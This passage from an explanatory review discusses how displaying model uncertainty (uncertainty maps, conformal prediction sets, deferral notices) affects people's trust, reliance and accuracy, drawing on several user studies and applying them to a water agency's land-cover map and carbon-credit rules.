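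The odds of a higher trust rating were 63% lower for maps that showed uncertainty than for maps that did not. Among the maps that showed it, trust was lower when most states had moderate or high uncertainty. For maps with mostly low uncertainty, the estimated odds were 39% lower than for maps without uncertainty, but the difference was not statistically significant. Srivastava and colleagues call low uncertainty neutral for trust, but the study may have been too small to detect a modest loss.

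Uncertainty lowered ratings for "error-free", "correct" and "accurate" the most, and had no significant effect on "fair" and "honest". Readers doubted the data more than the mapmaker. That may be the right response, since the details of a highly uncertain map deserve less trust, but the study can't confirm this because the uncertainty levels were artificial and nobody used the maps to make a decision.

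Srivastava and colleagues also describe earlier work with better results. When weather maps included a range of likely values, people took better precautions and were as willing to use the forecast again. Unlike users of land-cover maps, people who use a weather forecast find out the next day whether it was right.

### Trust among the people who label

Annotators in an active learning loop mostly see the model's least certain predictions. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) tested how this affects trust, with 605 online participants. Each learned to recognise a dog breed, then checked 25 of a classifier's labels as if training it. The groups differed in which images they saw and how the screen displayed the classifier's confidence, from no display to detailed scatter plots. Everyone then judged the classifier's labels on 25 new images without any confidence display.

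| Images checked during training | Labels changed in the test | Trust during the test (1 to 7) | Trust afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence only | 22% | 5.23 | 3.98 |
| Random | 17% | 5.68 | 4.50 |
| High confidence only | 11% | 5.89 | 4.87 |

The classifier was simulated and did not learn from the corrections, and every group's test images had the same mix of easy and hard cases. The differences in trust therefore came from what people had seen earlier, not from how well the classifier did in the test. The choice of images also mattered more than the choice of display, which had an effect only in combination with it.

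The agency's colleague who labels the most uncertain pixels every week may therefore come to think the map is worse than it is. The random pixels already included in each round might help. Iuzzolino and colleagues suggest random or ordered queries as a compromise between what the model learns and how much people trust it, but they did not test a mixture like the agency's. Their participants had no special expertise and spent five to ten minutes on the task, so the effect on a botanist over a season could be smaller or larger. The study counted changed labels but did not measure how many of the changes were corrections.

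### Decisions with prediction sets

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on decisions, from a randomised trial with 450 people. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in online comments, or the type of a name in a sentence. A third got no help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw conformal prediction sets. The three-answer lists and the conformal sets contained the right answer equally often, but the conformal sets were smaller when the model was more confident.

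People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists in all three tasks, and more accurate than with no help. In the emotion task, they reached 59.1% accuracy with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. People also seemed to take the stated confidence level seriously. When the sets had a stated 94% chance of containing the right answer, people chose from them 95% of the time. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

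The sets helped most when they held a single class, which is when the model was most certain. Larger sets marked cases that people without help also found hard. This matters because the argument is that the benefit comes from the uncertain places. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found a somewhat different pattern in another large online experiment. Prediction sets were no better than showing the model's top answers on easy images, and sometimes worse, but they offered some advantage on images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small.

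Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the value of prediction sets is hard to establish because the coverage guarantee has no clear connection to what a decision-maker wants to know. Singh and colleagues suggest that pixels whose set contains only pine could direct clearing "with a 90% probability", but a clearing team wants to know whether a particular stand is pine, and the guarantee is an average over all sets. Suppose 600 of 1,000 pixels have a single class and 400 have several. If the single class is right at 510 pixels and the longer sets contain the right class at 390, coverage is exactly 90%, but only 85% of the single-class pixels are right. The agency should measure accuracy on the single-class pixels before it gives the teams a percentage.

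### Telling people that the model has deferred

When the agency defers a pixel to its botanist, it can choose whether to mention that the model was unsure and whether to show the model's guess. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested both choices on photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. They asked 198 people whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. A model had deferred all 80, and the researchers picked them so that the model was right on exactly half.

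| What people saw with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| Only that the model had deferred | 61.9% |

Bondi and colleagues think that people concentrated harder when they knew the model had deferred. Showing people the model's prediction lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. Compared with seeing nothing from the model, seeing only its prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points when the model was wrong and raised it by 5.1 points when the model was right. People tended to make the same mistakes as the model, so they already agreed with many of its correct answers and had less to gain from seeing them.

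If these two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help once the model was right on more than about 63% of the deferred photographs (8.7 ÷ 13.8). The model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. The agency could calculate the model's accuracy on the agency's own deferred pixels before deciding whether to hide the prediction. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would carry over to other datasets or to experts. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew about the deferral, but otherwise responded somewhat differently.

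Bondi and colleagues estimate that reviewing only deferred photographs would take about three hours a month instead of 302. The 302-hour figure assumes ten seconds for every photograph. At the one second they allow for easy ones, a full review would take closer to 30 hours, so deferral would cut the time about tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

### An uncertainty map in experts' hands

The closest test of a per-pixel uncertainty map comes from cancer treatment. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025), four experienced oncologists corrected a model's outlines of the prostate and rectum on scans of 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the model's original outlines again with a coloured uncertainty map laid over the scan.

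Three of the four worked 14% to 33% faster, saving roughly one to two minutes per patient, and the fourth reported no change. Three found the map helpful. The one who didn't had the largest change in ratings, with lower confidence in the final outlines of both organs.

Rogowski and colleagues expected the oncologists to concentrate on the uncertain areas, but the biggest change was in areas of low uncertainty around the prostate, where the oncologists edited 50% fewer voxels. This fits the claim that uncertainty maps help people decide where to spend their time, but it could also be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The study compared the edited outlines with the model's and with each other, not with an independent correct outline, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Everyone also did the task without the uncertainty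 map before doing it with the map, so practice may explain some of the time saved.

### Less checking where the map looks certain

In the last section's catchment example, a fifth of the land was flagged. The map was right at 60% of flagged pixels and 95% of the rest, so a third of its errors (4 of every 12) were on unflagged land. If automation bias led rangers to stop checking unflagged land, those errors would remain, including the wattle that the model confidently maps as gum.

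Other experiments suggest the risk is real. In *Why not both?* (2023), people who saw the model's confidence in each prediction relied on it 9.8% more when it was confident, but they had no information about how often confident predictions were wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment with a language model, marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the model more but did not help them find its errors. Showing uncertainty about the relations between statements made people check fewer outside sources.

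Stating uncertainty as a frequency can help, for example "the map is right at about 60 of every 100 places like this". *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found that calibrated frequencies helped people match their reliance to the model's uncertainty. But showing uncertainty did not reduce over-reliance, measured as how often people switched to a wrong suggestion. The agency could also require rangers to check a few random unflagged stands on every patrol, which would find some places where the map is confident but wrong, whatever the display looks like.

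### When people with help do worse than the model

A person working with a model doesn't always do better than the model alone. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, the model's top answers were more accurate than those of people who had its help in two of the three tasks, including the emotion task, where the model was right 67.2% of the time. In the photograph task, people beat the model even without help, but its prediction sets tended to make them less accurate on the kinds of object it recognised poorly.

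One response is deferral, which the chest X-ray system described earlier used. If the model keeps the pixels it handles better than people do, people can't make those answers worse. But deferral depends on knowing how accurate people are on the deferred cases, and Bondi and colleagues showed that their accuracy changes with what they are told. An agency that estimates its botanist's accuracy from old records should measure it again once deferral starts.

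### Displays that confuse and maps that users reject

An uncertainty map gives the reader a second layer to interpret. Srivastava and colleagues describe a study of COVID-19 forecasts in which trust rose as the display included more forecasts, then levelled off and fell as it became more complex. A simpler display may be enough, since a survey cited by Rogowski and colleagues found that radiotherapy staff preferred two levels to a continuous scale like the one Rogowski and colleagues used. For rangers, a map with two colours, "checked or reliable" and "look before acting", would probably work better than entropy in nats. The analyst can keep the full scores for choosing queries.

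Users may also abandon a map once they see its weak areas. Iuzzolino and colleagues cite research in which trust fell more after a wrong recommendation than it rose after a correct one. If that holds for maps, a ranger who finds two wrong stands may not use the next version, however much the agency has improved it. Flagging the stands in advance might make the errors less surprising, but none of these experiments followed users from a flagged error to its correction. Letting users correct the map might also help. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), an article on data visualisation, describes research suggesting that people trust models more when they can make small adjustments to the output. It argues for matching trust to a model's reliability, which would sometimes mean lowering trust.

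### What institutions do with uncertainty

None of these experiments involved land managers, forest patrols or statistical offices, and Singh and colleagues give no example of such a group changing a decision because of a pixel's uncertainty score. Some of the machine-learning datasets they reviewed, including forest disturbance alerts and maps of Canadian forests, come with uncertainty information, but this does not show that patrols or foresters use it. Living England is a clear case of use, but by the map's own makers, who send surveyors where their model needs more data.

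Practical obstacles may slow adoption more than distrust does. Leitão and colleagues argue that learned deferral is hard to adopt partly because an organisation's own decisions determine which outcomes it sees. In fraud detection, for example, a company never learns whether a purchase it declined was honest. Similarly, if the agency's clearing teams visit only stands mapped as pine, their reports won't include the pines the map missed.

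The strongest institutional demand for uncertainty information comes from payment rules. Many of the datasets that include it cover stored carbon or forest structure, and Singh and colleagues attribute this to carbon credits. They report that protocols such as the Climate Action Reserve's base payments on the lower end of a prediction interval instead of the central estimate, to avoid paying for carbon that hasn't been stored.

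Under such a rule, a project earns fewer credits when its estimate is more uncertain. A project with a central estimate of 10,000 tonnes and an interval from 7,000 to 13,000 earns credits for 7,000 tonnes. Four times as many random samples would roughly halve the interval, to between 8,500 and 11,500, so the project would earn credits for another 1,500 tonnes if the central estimate stayed the same. Collecting the samples is worthwhile if it costs less than the extra credits are worth. This gives landowners a reason to collect data whether or not they trust the map.

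The rule requires an interval for the whole project, which an uncertainty map doesn't supply by itself. Suppose each of 100 pixels holds 10 tonnes, give or take 5. Adding up the lower ends gives a lower end of 500 tonnes for the project. If the pixels' errors were independent, the total would be 1,000 tonnes, give or take only 50, and the lower end would be 950. Neighbouring pixels partly share their errors, so the right lower end is somewhere between 500 and 950. Singh and colleagues also warn that common methods for calculating such intervals don't guarantee that they contain the true value as often as stated, so the lower end may be too high or too low. Statistical offices face the same issue when they report areas.

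The water agency could test the effect on its own staff with pixels from its accuracy sample, where it knows the true class. Twenty rangers would each decide whether to accept the map's label at the same 60 pixels, including some where the map is confident but wrong, and a random half would also see the uncertainty map. The agency would measure warranted reliance by counting the correct labels accepted and the wrong labels rejected, and would measure trust with a short questionnaire. With ten rangers in each group, only a large difference would be distinguishable from chance. To learn about adoption, the agency would have to check a year later which teams still open the map before they plan their work.
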